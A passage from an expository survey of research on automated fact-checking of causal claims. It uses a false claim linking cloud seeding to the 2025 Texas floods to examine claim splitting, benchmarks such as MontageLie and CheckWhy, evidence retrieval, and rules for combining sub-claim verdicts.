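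Lu and colleagues trained a small network to decide, for each statement, whether to split it again. The network's reward is the verifier's average confidence in the new pieces minus its confidence in the statement before the split. For claims of two or four facts taken from Perplexity AI's answers, accuracy was 0.12 higher on average than with fixed splitting prompts. For claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose but accuracy hardly improved.

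This reward could encourage the network to drop causal links. A verifier with good evidence would have high confidence that the Guadalupe flooded and that Rainmaker seeded clouds, but lower confidence about whether the seeding caused the flood. A split that omitted the causal link would therefore raise average confidence, and the network would be rewarded for leaving out the false part of the claim.

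Magomere and colleagues use a better training signal. They reward their splitter when the verifier reaches the correct verdict on the original sentence, and they add a checklist for the quality of the sub-claims. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached an average macro-F1 of 71.75% across six test settings.

| Splitting method | Average sub-claims per input | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
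| FActScore's prompt | 22.92 | 65.51% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.33 | 69.76% |
| Lu and colleagues' learned splitting | 1.66 | 65.91% |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, untrained | 7.75 | 69.17% |
| Magomere and colleagues' trained splitter | 8.14 | 71.75% |

This splitter would miss a reward whenever dropping a causal link led to a wrong verdict. But the rewards were based on sentences from chatbot-written biographies, which probably contain few invented explanations, so the splitter may have had little training on such explanations.

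### How a false claim can pass with every part true

The table shows how two hypothetical splitters divide the cloud-seeding claim. Splitter A returns the event and the cause, while Splitter B also returns the link between them.

| Sub-claim | Splitter A | Splitter B |
|---|---|---|
| The Guadalupe River flooded on 4 July | supported | supported |
| Rainmaker seeded clouds on 2 July | supported | supported |
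| The seeding on 2 July caused the flood on 4 July | not produced | refuted |
| Verdict if every part must hold | **supported** | **refuted** |

With Splitter A, the search finds good evidence, the verifier labels both sub-claims correctly, and the aggregation rule is as strict as possible, yet the pipeline still labels the false claim true. A better search engine or a stronger verifier would not help, because neither receives the false statement. The record of the check would also look convincing, with two supported sub-claims and a reliable source for each.

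Comparing the list with the original sentence in both directions makes the error easier to see. Wanner and colleagues' filter checks whether the sentence supports each sub-claim, but not whether the sub-claims together support the sentence. Splitter A's sub-claims don't, because a flood and a flight could both have happened without being connected.

Splitter A would do no harm if the cause were invented, like the dam release, because the verifier could reject that sub-claim and therefore the whole claim. So a researcher who tested a pipeline only on invented causes would miss this fault.

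Magomere and colleagues come closest to a safeguard, because their third step explicitly mentions causal relationships and gives "X happened because Y" as an example. The model should therefore have noted any cause in the sentence before it writes its sub-claims. The safeguard is incomplete because the final step's list of what to preserve (numbers, time, place, comparisons, negations and attributions) omits causes, although the general instructions do ask the model to maintain relationships between claims.

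The checklist used in training has a similar gap. A second language model judges each sub-claim separately, on criteria such as whether it is verifiable and names things clearly, and none of the criteria would reveal a missing sub-claim. The three people who evaluated the finished splits did have to check that causal and other relationships had been preserved. They agreed least often on this criterion, which also covered other distortions of meaning, with agreement in 73.6% of cases.

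Leaving a composite claim whole can also lead to errors. Magomere and colleagues found a recurring pattern among their system's mistakes in which the splitter left a composite claim whole and the verifier accepted it on partial evidence. In one example, the claim was that Frederick Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons and received three high honours in his postgraduate studies there. According to the evidence, he was a Fellow of the college and had received three high honours. The verifier treated fellowship as attendance and marked the claim "supported". This example involves no causal link, and Magomere and colleagues do not count how often the pattern occurred. Still, an undivided "because" claim seems open to the same mistake, since evidence for the flood and the flight covers most of its words.

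Their tests on BingChat, a set of long answers from Microsoft Copilot, suggest how much coarse splitting can hide. Lu and colleagues' method made very few splits in these answers, and the pipeline recognised 93.69% of those that deserved "supported" but only 8.02% of those that didn't. With Magomere and colleagues' splitter, the figures were 61.06% and 50.00%.

A splitter for causal claims thus needs to separate the parts and also keep the causal link between them as a sub-claim. The link always overlaps with the other sub-claims because it must mention the two things it connects. Wanner and colleagues criticise this kind of overlap in biographies, where it makes errors harder to locate. The overlap does less harm in a causal claim if the system also checks the event and the cause separately, because when both pass and the link fails, the error must be in the connection.

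### MontageLie: true events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) measured how a checker performs when it ignores the relationships between true statements. Its benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 instances, 666 drawn from television transcripts and 637 from books. Each instance starts with a long source text and a correct summary of it. GPT-4o mini broke the summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new summary in which each event appeared to follow the one before it in the shuffled list.

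Every event in the new summary occurs in the story, but the wrong order can suggest a false cause. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then breaks up with him and later goes out with John. The reordered version puts Amy going out with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

Each instance has four such "lies", which differ in how many pairs of events are in the wrong order. In the easiest version, 80–90% of the pairs are wrong, and in the hardest, only 5–15% are. Systems scored each summary on how well it matched the source. Zheng and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a correct summary gets a higher score than a false one. Random scoring would get an AUC of 50%, and a perfect system would get 100%.

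| System | What it judges | Easiest | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini | each fact separately | 50.85 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore | each sentence separately | 56.51 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | the whole summary | 68.77 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini | each fact, plus the order of events | 69.06 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore did no better than chance. The same model scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole summary, so the loss came from the method, not the model's ability. Whole-text reading was still far from reliable. Among the open models that used it, Qwen3-32B averaged 63.49 and Llama 3.3 70B only 58.71.

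DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It sorts the facts in a summary into events, which have a place in time, and descriptions, which don't. After checking each fact against the source, it compares the order of the confirmed events in the summary with their order in the source. The score is:

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

Here E is the share of event facts that the source confirms, D is the same share for descriptions, and α is the proportion of all facts that are events. O measures the order of events, and is 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 when every pair is reversed.

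A summary with eight events and two descriptions, all true, would get a perfect FActScore. But if a quarter of the event pairs are in the wrong order, O is 0.75 and DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80.

Restoring the order of the facts raised DoveScore's average to nearly 15 points above FActScore's, but only about one point above the average from asking GPT-4o mini to judge the whole text. On the hardest version, DoveScore did slightly worse than the whole-text method. Its main advantage is that it can show whether a summary lost points for false facts or for facts in the wrong order.

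DoveScore would not catch the Texas claim if the splitter omitted the causal link. The seeding came before the flood, so the events are in the right order. E and O would both be 1, and the claim would get a perfect score. Many invented causal links have this form, because people tend to blame an event on something that happened shortly before it.

MontageLie also differs from fact-checking in several ways. Its texts are retold stories, the system receives the full source and does not have to search for evidence, and a language model wrote all the lies. The shuffling was random, so no one chose an order to suggest a particular cause. Human checkers confirmed that the meaning had changed in almost all of the 200 lies they looked at, but they were not asked what cause a reader would infer. The results are strong evidence that splitting can destroy the relationships between true statements, and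 weaker evidence about false causes. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a current one might do much better on the whole text, but it could not do much better with a method that discards the order before the model makes its judgement.

### Whether splitting improves verdicts

The usual argument for splitting is that narrower questions help retrieve better evidence. Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 claims by having retrieval systems pick out the relevant paragraphs of PolitiFact's own articles. With human-written questions, the best system's F1 rose from 36.9 to 59.6. With model-generated questions, it reached 44.7, and two of the four systems did worse than with the original claim. The benefit therefore depended heavily on question quality.

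Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that better evidence leads to better verdicts only under certain conditions. They collected 399 composite claims from rumours that spread on Twitter during five breaking news events, and split them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. The researchers then varied what the open model Qwen3-14B received and asked it whether each whole claim was true or false, leaving out claims whose correct label was "unverified".

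| What the model received | Macro-F1 | Difference from the whole claim |
|---|---|---|
| The whole claim with all the evidence | 0.5643 | – |
| Sub-claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.5808 | +0.0165 |
| The same, plus the correct label for each sub-claim | 0.5872 | +0.0229 |
| Sub-claims, each with its own evidence | 0.5485 | −0.0158 |
| The same, plus the correct label for each sub-claim | 0.6268 | +0.0625 |

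The gain of 0.0625 is the study's main positive result, but the model needed the correct labels as well as separate evidence to achieve it. A working system does not have these labels because it has to predict them. When the researchers withheld the labels, the model with separate evidence scored lower than it had on the undivided claim, although its balanced accuracy (the average recall for the two labels) was slightly higher.

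The best macro-F1 was only 0.63, even though the model had the right label and evidence for every sub-claim. Judging the parts correctly was evidently not enough to judge the whole claim, so combining the verdicts is a problem in itself.

The researchers also replaced the correct labels with predicted ones. With separate evidence, Qwen3-14B's own predictions gave a macro-F1 of 0.5964, still above the score for the whole claim. With repeated evidence, the score fell to 0.4335. Wrong labels lowered the score much more when the evidence was not separated by sub-claim.

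Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining, by labelling a sub-claim "unverified", does less harm than giving a wrong answer. They base this on a comparison of Qwen3-14B with a smaller graph neural network trained on the rumour data. The network abstained on 35% of sub-claims, against 15.8% for Qwen3-14B, and its labels were much less accurate overall. But when each sub-claim had its own evidence, replacing the correct labels with the network's lowered macro-F1 by only 0.0429, not much more than the 0.0304 drop with Qwen's.

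That interpretation is reasonable, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the network's results varied widely from run to run. A direct test would vary only how often a single model abstains. Abstaining also has a drawback for partly true claims. The network identified only 3.9% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31.4% for Qwen. A system that marks the Texas link "unverified" avoids endorsing it, but the reader doesn't learn that the evidence rules it out.

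Two other datasets had neither separate evidence nor labels for each sub-claim, so the model received all the evidence with every sub-claim. On 1,181 composite claims from MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects, macro-F1 fell by 0.0672, from 0.7550 to 0.6878. On 163 claims about COVID-19, it fell by 0.0113, which could easily be chance. Repeating the evidence is probably more realistic, because a simple pipeline may retrieve documents once for the whole claim and reuse them for every part.

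### Why the studies disagree

Akhter and colleagues summarise earlier research, which produced conflicting results on whether splitting claims improves fact-checking. Tang and colleagues, who built a fact-checking model called MiniCheck, found in 2024 that language models could check facts well without splitting. Wanner and colleagues found that the effect of splitting depended on the method, and Hu and colleagues, in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that it depended on several factors, including how the splitter works and how the system assigns evidence to sub-claims. Much of the disagreement disappears when these conditions are considered separately.

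The benefit of splitting depends partly on the strength of the verifier. According to Lu and colleagues, Hu's team found that splitting helps weak verifiers more than strong ones, because it gives them simpler statements to judge. A model that can already handle a composite sentence gains less from splitting and can still be misled by the splitter's mistakes. This would fit the MiniCheck result, since MiniCheck specialises in comparing statements with documents. It also suggests that gains measured on small or old models may shrink as verifiers improve.

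Splitting a claim into more parts can also make a verifier reject more true claims. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true sub-claims, its errors are independent, and a claim passes only if every part does. A true claim with three parts would then fail 14% of the time, and one with 20 parts would fail 64% of the time. Lu and colleagues' results show the same tendency. On Perplexity AI claims that already contained only one fact, Wanner's very fine splitter gave an accuracy of 0.241, while a coarser prompt called WiCE reached 0.762 with the same verifier and retrieved evidence. Similarly, FActScore's prompt generated statements such as "1942 is a year" from the sentence about Harrison Ford's birth, and the true sentence was judged unsupported.

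Results also depend on how much of a claim's meaning comes from the connections between its parts. A biography is close to a list, so its facts keep their meaning when separated. A story depends on the order of events, which is why FActScore failed completely on MontageLie. A "because" claim similarly depends on the causal link between its parts. Splitting can therefore improve the average result over many types of claim even if it fails on every invented link.

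In other cases the difficulty is in the reasoning, which splitting may not fix. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V et al., 2025) studied QuanTemp, a dataset of real-world claims about numbers and dates. It found "reasoning drift" on about 34% of the claims, in which a model starts on the right track and then abandons it after misreading the evidence. One claim was that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure and another gave an equivalent amount in dollars. The model treated these as contradictory and answered "conflicting" when the correct label was "true". It already had the evidence it needed, so a finer split would not necessarily have helped.

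Chungkham and colleagues treat the need for splitting mainly as a sign that a claim is difficult. They class a claim as simple if a model can judge it correctly without sub-questions, and as complex otherwise. For a claim that looks complex, their system generates several lines of reasoning and a trained model chooses the best. They report improvements of 18.8% on QuanTemp and 21.27% on ClaimDecomp over a single attempt. These gains come from the extra attempts, so they are not evidence that splitting works. They show that the same computing effort can improve results while leaving the original sentence intact.

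A claim that gives a true event a false explanation has only three parts, so fewer errors can accumulate than in a long biography, but leaving out the link defeats the purpose of the check. A sensible design would keep the link as a separate sub-claim and search for evidence on each part. It could also ask a model to judge the undivided sentence. If the sentence fails while every sub-claim passes, the splitter may have lost something, and a person or a second model can compare the sub-claims with the original. None of these studies tested this combination of checks on invented links.

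## Checking whether the stated cause produced the event

After a splitter keeps the causal link as a sub-claim, the system needs evidence about that link. Gauges can record a river's rise and flight logs can record a plane's route, but no instrument records that one event caused another. A checker has to infer causation from other facts, and needs more than proximity between the alleged cause and the event. Science Feedback compares the seeding flight to a cigarette butt in the ashes of a burnt-down house, which does not show that the cigarette started the fire.

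### Four tests of a causal link

Fact-checks of the Texas claim drew on four kinds of evidence, and the same four apply to most claims about physical causes.

| Test | Supports the link | Counts against the link |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | A documented process leads from the cause to an effect of this kind and size | No such process exists, or it is too weak |
| Timing and place | The cause came first, and near enough for the process to work | The cause came too late, too early or too far away |
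| The case without the cause | The event would not have happened | The event would have happened anyway |
| Rival explanation | Other known causes cannot account for the event | A well-supported cause accounts for all of it |

Cloud seeding passes a loose version of the mechanism test because it is a real technique for producing more rain, but its estimated effect is too small to explain the Texas storm. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives estimates of 0 to 20% extra precipitation. A meteorologist told Czopek that the storm dropped 4 to 6 inches an hour at times. Even if someone had seeded it and gained the full 20%, five-sixths of the rain would have fallen without seeding.

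The seeding flight came before the flood, but too early to have caused it. EBU Spotlight cites a North Dakota fact sheet that puts the time from seeding to rain at about 30 minutes, and the flood came more than a day after the flight. The seeding was also in the wrong place. Bart Geerts, a cloud-seeding researcher at the University of Wyoming, told Science Feedback that the company had seeded at least 30 miles from the Guadalupe's watershed.

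Checkers can't observe July 2025 without the cloud-seeding flight, so they need other evidence of what would have happened. One option is a forecast made before the alleged cause, such as the forecasts of weekend rain that AP cited. Insurance Journal's *Misinformation on Cloud Seeding Swirls After Deadly Texas Floods* (2025) reports that the National Weather Service warned of locally heavy rain in parts of Texas days in advance. Those forecasts concerned rain, not a 26-foot rise in a river, so they only partly support the conclusion that the flood would have happened without the flight.

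Computer models are another substitute. Geerts said his group's modelling indicated that seeding the storm itself, on the night of 3–4 July, would have made very little difference. He seems to have relied on earlier simulations, since he offered to run new ones for this flood. His answer is still useful because it does not depend on Rainmaker's account of when and where it flew.

This third test can mislead when there is a backup cause. If two storms were each big enough to flood the river, the river would still have flooded with only one of them, but it would be odd to conclude that neither storm caused the flood.

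The rival explanation for the flood is that moisture from Barry's remnants and the Gulf of Mexico rose over the Balcones Escarpment, a line of cliffs that can increase rainfall, and fell as rain on steep land with soil that absorbs little water. A CBS News meteorologist called the result a textbook case for flash flooding. A rival explanation rarely refutes a claim, because an event can have several causes. Climate change may have added to the rain, for example, but Barry would still be a cause. To refute the claim, the rival explanation has to account for the whole event, or another test has to rule out the alleged cause.

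To confirm a causal link, a checker needs good results on all four tests, but a clear failure on mechanism or timing is enough to refute it. The Texas claim fails all four, so it is easy to refute.

### Finding evidence before anyone has published a rebuttal

On 5 July 2025, as the cloud-seeding posts spread, a search for "Rainmaker" and "Texas flood" would probably have returned reports of the flood and posts repeating the claim. PolitiFact published its fact-check two days later. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that this lack of counter-evidence is normal, because misinformation spreads when credible information is scarce.

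The main example is a false claim that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. Before the fact-check, no source had reason to report that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers instead found that people believed the claim because they wrongly assumed the vaccines would contain squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

Glockner and colleagues took 100 claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had rated mostly false or worse, and set aside 25 that depended on material such as images or scam web pages. They sorted the other 75 by how the fact-checkers had mainly refuted them.

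| How the fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's reasoning or source did not support it | 35 |
| Found evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| Traced it to a source that is not credible, such as satire | 14 |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for it | 5 |
| Relied entirely on expert statements | 1 |

Automated systems generally look for evidence that contradicts the claim itself, but this was the main method for only 27% of these claims. The first and third methods, which cover 49 claims, require knowing what the claimant relied on, which a program cannot determine from the text of the claim alone. The sample is small and some claims fitted more than one method, but reclassifying a few claims would not close the gap.

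One of the 20 claims has the same form as the Texas claim. According to it, Barack Obama's policies had caused rolling blackouts in many parts of the country. Fact-checkers refuted it by showing that the blackouts had natural causes. Investigators often publish explanations of real events, but an invented event, such as the killing of the sharks, has no cause to investigate. A false cause for a real event may therefore be easier to refute than an invented event, though one example is not enough to measure how much easier.

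Some of the best evidence on the Texas claim predated it. GAO published its estimates of extra rainfall from cloud seeding in December 2024, before the flood, so a system would find them only by asking about the mechanism, with a query such as "How much can cloud seeding increase rainfall?" Other evidence became public only after the accusation. In his reply to the posts, Rainmaker's chief executive disclosed when the two seeded clouds had dissipated. On the day the claim began to spread, a system could therefore have rejected it because seeding adds too little rain to cause such a flood, but it might not have known when the clouds dissipated.

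Tests of fact-checking systems can hide this difficulty by supplying evidence that appeared after the fact-check, which Glockner and colleagues call leaked evidence. They examined 16,244 false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a large dataset with evidence collected through Google, and automatically detected leaks for 69.7% of them. They also trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the verdicts. On PolitiFact claims, it scored 59.3 (micro-F1, which here equals accuracy) on those with a detected leak and 25.9 on those without one.

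Researchers read the evidence for 100 claims without a detected leak. Only five had refuting evidence and no leak of any kind. Forty had supporting evidence, and in 35 of these that evidence was itself misinformation. A system that simply counts search results for and against a new claim could therefore accept a false one.

More searching does not necessarily help. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model with 9 billion parameters on 293 claims from three datasets. When the system searched small collections built from the annotators' evidence, a single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence. When it searched all of Wikipedia or large web archives, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Letting the model ask follow-up questions or choose its own searches did not recover the loss.

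With the small collections, the system also answered "not enough information" for 34 claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted", even though it had all the evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model itself gave no verdict on 15. On the other 18, it gave a verdict that automatic checks then overturned. Pavlíček and colleagues did not select causal claims, which need more inference and might produce more of these errors.

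### "Refuted" and "no evidence for it"

A causal link is refuted only when evidence shows that it is false, because a link with no evidence for it could still be true. Fact-checkers often blur this distinction. Science Feedback wrote in its summary that there is "no evidence" that cloud seeding caused the floods, but when it asked Geerts whether seeding could have caused them, he answered "Definitively no". A model given only the summary's first statement could reasonably choose "not enough evidence", but the full article justifies "refuted".

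*LLMpedia* (2026) has a language model write an encyclopedia and then checks the result. The judge may label a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains an explicit statement that contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the label is "insufficient". Without this rule, judges tend to treat missing evidence as refutation and so label too many claims false.

This rule suits dates and names better than causal links. The North Dakota fact sheet contradicts the Texas claim only when combined with the date of the flight and the time of the storm. A judge looking for one contradictory statement might answer "insufficient" even though the three facts together refute the link. An instruction for causal claims should let the model combine statements and require it to list the ones it used.

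A missing entry can also be good evidence. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) explain that it justifies "no" only if the record is complete and covers everything the question asks about. They tested three families of language models on questions where only the completeness of the record changed. The models often answered "no" based on partial records, especially when the text only implied that a record was partial. Changing the prompt reduced some of these errors but made the models answer "unknown" more often when the record was complete.

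Suppose a post alleged that a different company had secretly seeded the storm on 3 July. US operators must report such flights to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), so a checker might search its register and find nothing. But GAO's *Weather Modification* (2026) found the register incomplete and unreliable. Four of the ten states it examined had publicly reported activities that were missing from the register, and an estimated 78% of initial reports contained at least one error. According to Czopek, reports also typically appear about two months after the quarter ends, so a report of a July flight would appear around the end of November.

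The right label for the alleged cause would be "not enough evidence". A system could still refute the causal link, because Geerts's modelling suggests that even seeding the storm directly would have changed little. Systems should therefore check the link even when they can't establish whether the cause happened.

Several recent studies are relevant to how models come to confuse the two labels, but only one, on medical hypotheses, deals with causal claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a test on 300 claims that gave models only evidence written for other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model still reached a definite verdict on 43 claims, 32 of them "refuted". A 27-billion-parameter model did so on 21, 14 of them "refuted". The smaller model's verdict matched the one it gave with the right evidence in 33 of its 43 cases, so it may have been relying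 on what it learned in training.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to training. Developers commonly fine-tune verifiers on claims that come with complete evidence, so training never penalizes a model for keeping its verdict after the evidence is removed. The paper proposes training on each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, and rewarding abstention when the evidence is missing.

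The way a system calculates its verdict also matters. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested several models on 1,025 clinical claims with insufficient evidence. A small model that specialises in comparing pairs of sentences labelled only 5% of them correctly, largely because the scoring formula weighed support against contradiction and ignored neutral sentences. Qwen3 8B, a general language model, labelled 96% correctly using the same sentences, but it also answered "not enough evidence" for about a third of the claims that the evidence supported.

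A question format can remove the distinction between disproved and untested causal claims. *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of eight models on 17 medical hypotheses, 11 of them supported by research. The prompt tells the model to answer "No" if the scientific literature does not support the hypothesis, so "No" covers both cases.

### CheckWhy: causal claims with supplied evidence

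CheckWhy, Si and colleagues' dataset of "why" claims, avoids the retrieval problem by supplying the evidence. It has 19,596 instances in 6,532 sets of three. Each set pairs one claim with three bodies of evidence, one that supports it, one that refutes it and one that leaves it undecided. A model cannot do well by judging the claim's wording alone, because the same claim appears under all three labels.

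Si and colleagues started with 7,403 cause-and-effect pairs from WikiWhy, an existing collection of questions and answers. GPT-4 turned each pair into a claim and wrote the evidence:

- For "supports", it reasoned step by step from the cause to the effect, and those steps became the evidence.
- For "refutes", it first invented an opposite effect and then reasoned from the cause to that. For the claim that military crises reduced the silver in Roman coins, the opposite effect might be that the silver content rose.
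- For "not enough info", the researchers either removed some evidence at random or mixed supporting and refuting evidence.

They also added 8 to 12 distracting statements on similar subjects. Annotators edited the results and discarded poor ones. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's κ, was 0.75. Each supporting or refuting instance has an argument structure, a diagram of which statements lead to which. These structures average 3.14 reasoning steps.

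In the basic test, a model received the claim, the distractors and only the starting points of the argument, so it had to supply the intermediate steps itself. The table shows accuracy for four of the seven models.

| Model | Three labels | Two labels | Two labels, with argument structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 73.3% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
| Transformer-XH, fine-tuned | 63.2% | 78.9% | 90.4% |
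| ChatGPT | 37.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | 62.5% | 72.8% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4 scored 62.5% on the basic test and 72.8% when it was given the argument structure, which also contains intermediate facts missing from the basic test. Those extra facts probably helped more than the structure did, because GPT-4 scored 72.5% in another test where it received all the facts, unsorted and with distractors, and had to work out the structure itself. When it had to write out the whole argument from the starting points alone, its accuracy was 57.0%, lower than when it gave only a verdict.

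BERT may have outperformed GPT-4 for reasons other than better causal reasoning. BERT had trained on thousands of CheckWhy examples and could learn how GPT-4 tends to write supporting and refuting evidence, while GPT-4 saw only a few examples in its prompt.

GPT-4 may also have lost marks by trusting its own correct knowledge over the evidence it was given. The original cause-and-effect pairs came from a collection of real explanations, so the refuting evidence often has to contradict reality. Si and colleagues suggest this conflict as a reason for the low scores and acknowledge that a label may not match the real world. CheckWhy therefore measures whether a model follows the evidence it receives, a useful skill but a different one from knowing whether a cause produced an event.

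*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that how researchers construct cases of insufficient evidence determines what a verifier can be said to have learned from them. CheckWhy's third label, "not enough info", covers both missing evidence and conflicting evidence, which AVeriTeC labels separately. GPT-4's drop to 49.6% with three labels could partly reflect this ambiguity.

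CheckWhy's biggest limitation for claims about true events is that its refuting evidence leads from the cause to the opposite effect. For the Texas claim, this would be evidence that cloud seeding kept the river low, but the river did flood. Evidence consistent with both the flight and the flood, but against a causal link between them, would have to be constructed differently. There also appear to be no published CheckWhy scores for current models, which are several generations newer than GPT-4.

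### Comparing causes by rule

The rule-based system that Rebboud and colleagues built recognises four relations between events.

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | One event produces another | An earthquake causes deaths |
| Prevent | One event stops another from happening | An immune response prevents infection |
| Intend | Someone acts to bring about an event, which may or may not follow | A company markets a product to boost sales |
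| Enable | A condition helps make an event possible | Internet access enables students to take online courses |

Separating "intend" from "cause" helps with claims like the Texas one. Rainmaker intended to produce rain, and the posts treated that intention as evidence that Rainmaker had caused the flood.

The rules label a claim "supported" if the claim and the evidence contain matching events with the same relation. They label it "refuted" if an event causes an outcome in one text but prevents it in the other. A third rule labels the claim "supported" if the relations in the evidence form a consistent chain from the claim's cause to its effect. A fourth compares pieces of evidence with each other and flags possible cherry-picking if the same relation connects different events.

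One worked example is the claim that the sumo wrestler Toyozakura Toshiaki committed match-fixing, ending his career in 2011. According to the evidence, he had to retire that April after an investigation found him guilty.

1. From the claim, the system extracts "match-fixing causes the end of his career".
2. From the evidence, it extracts "investigation causes retirement".
3. A model compares events across the two texts and finds that the match-fixing caused the investigation.
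4. A similarity score of 0.67, above the threshold of 0.54, identifies "retire" with "ending".
5. The system joins the links. Match-fixing caused the investigation, which caused the retirement, so match-fixing ended his career and the claim is supported.

The last step assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Rebboud and colleagues adopt this as the prevailing view while noting that it is disputed. A standard counterexample is a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the survival, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger.

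The system could also accept the Texas claim by transitivity: cloud seeding causes rain, and rain caused the flood, so seeding caused the flood. Each premise is reasonable, but they refer to different rain. Any rain from the seeding fell from two small clouds on 2 July, while the flood came from a huge storm two days later. A similarity score could easily match the two rainfalls, and Liu and colleagues found that language models also rely on similarity of meaning when they judge explanations.

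The rules don't handle rival explanations well either. Evidence that Barry's remnants caused the flood does not trigger the rule for "refuted", which would require evidence that seeding prevented a flood. If another source attributed the flood to the steep terrain, the two sources would share a relation and an effect but name different causes. The fourth rule could then flag accurate, compatible evidence as cherry-picking.

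Even on the 86 pairs picked to suit its rules, the system scored 0.50 to 0.67 lower than GPT-4o mini. On the 1,759 AVeriTeC claims with causal relations, the better of its two versions gave a verdict for 37% and was right on 52% of those. Always answering "refuted" would have been right more often, since 61% of the claims were refuted. The system also cannot answer "not enough evidence".

Rebboud and colleagues describe a system that failed to connect the claim that 5G, the mobile phone technology, causes infertility with evidence that non-ionising radiation does not. 5G uses non-ionising radiation, so the evidence refutes the claim, but the system had no record that one was a type of the other. The same gap would affect evidence about mechanisms in the Texas case, where the claim concerns one company's flight and GAO's estimates concern cloud seeding in general. Rebboud and colleagues suggest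 adding a knowledge base of such categories and recording the time and place of each event. These additions would help with the timing test, but the system would also need to record the size of each effect to detect when a real mechanism was too weak to produce the event.

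## Combining the verdicts on the parts

A pipeline that judges the event, the cause and the causal link separately still has to combine those verdicts into one for the whole claim. When the event is true but the explanation is false, some common aggregation rules label the claim true even if every part verdict is correct.

### The main rules

Suppose a claim has n parts and a verifier gives each one a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be true. If the scores are p₁ to pₙ, the main rules are:

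- Every part must hold: the claim's score is the lowest part score, min(p₁, …, pₙ). With labels instead of scores, one refuted part refutes the claim.
- Majority vote: the claim is supported if more than half of its parts score above 0.5.
- Average share supported: (p₁ + … + pₙ) ÷ n. With yes-or-no verdicts, this is the proportion of parts that are true.
- Weighting by importance: (w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ), where each w is the weight of a part.
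- A model decides: a language model reads the claim and the part verdicts, then chooses a verdict without a formula.

The first rule is the strictest. *VeriTrail* (2025), which describes a system for tracing unsupported statements in AI-generated text, allows the label "Fully Supported" only if the evidence supports every part. *DecomposeRL* (2026) similarly instructs a language model to answer "supported" only if the answers to a set of questions confirm every part of the claim, and "refuted" if any answer contradicts a part. The model must list the parts itself before looking for an answer to each. This offers some protection against a dropped causal link. If no question covers whether the seeding caused the flood, the model should answer "not enough information", provided it notices the link when listing the parts.

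FActScore averages the verdicts. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, this assumes that every fact is equally important. That may be reasonable for a biography, but it doesn't suit a "because" claim, where the event is often common knowledge and the causal link is what's disputed.

Majority voting has a similar weakness, and it seems to matter in practice, judging by the rumours that Akhter and colleagues collected. About 81 of their 399 claims were false, but only about 97 of the 1,169 sub-claims were. Even if all 97 came from false claims, those claims would average only 1.2 false parts each, while claims in general had almost three parts. A majority vote would therefore probably fail to refute many of the false claims. The low count of false sub-claims may be partly due to the annotation method, since the annotators used only articles from around the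 time of each event and marked a third of the sub-claims "unverified".

### The Texas claim under each rule

Suppose a verifier gives the flood a score of 0.98, the cloud seeding 0.95 and the causal link 0.10. The table shows the result under each fixed rule and what happens if the splitter leaves out the link. The weighted version counts the link twice as much as each of the other parts.

| Rule | All three parts | Link left out |
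|---|---|---|
| Every part must hold | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Majority vote | supported, 2 of 3 | supported, 2 of 2 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average | 0.53 | 0.97 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only the strict rule rejects the claim, and only if the link is on the list. The average of 0.68 is a correct estimate of the share of parts that are true, but it is not the probability that the whole claim is true.

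Multiplying the scores gives 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.093, which is close to the minimum. But the product is the chance that all three statements are true only if the statements are independent, and these are not. If the link is true, then the river flooded and Rainmaker seeded clouds, so the chance that all three are true is the chance that the link is true, 0.10.

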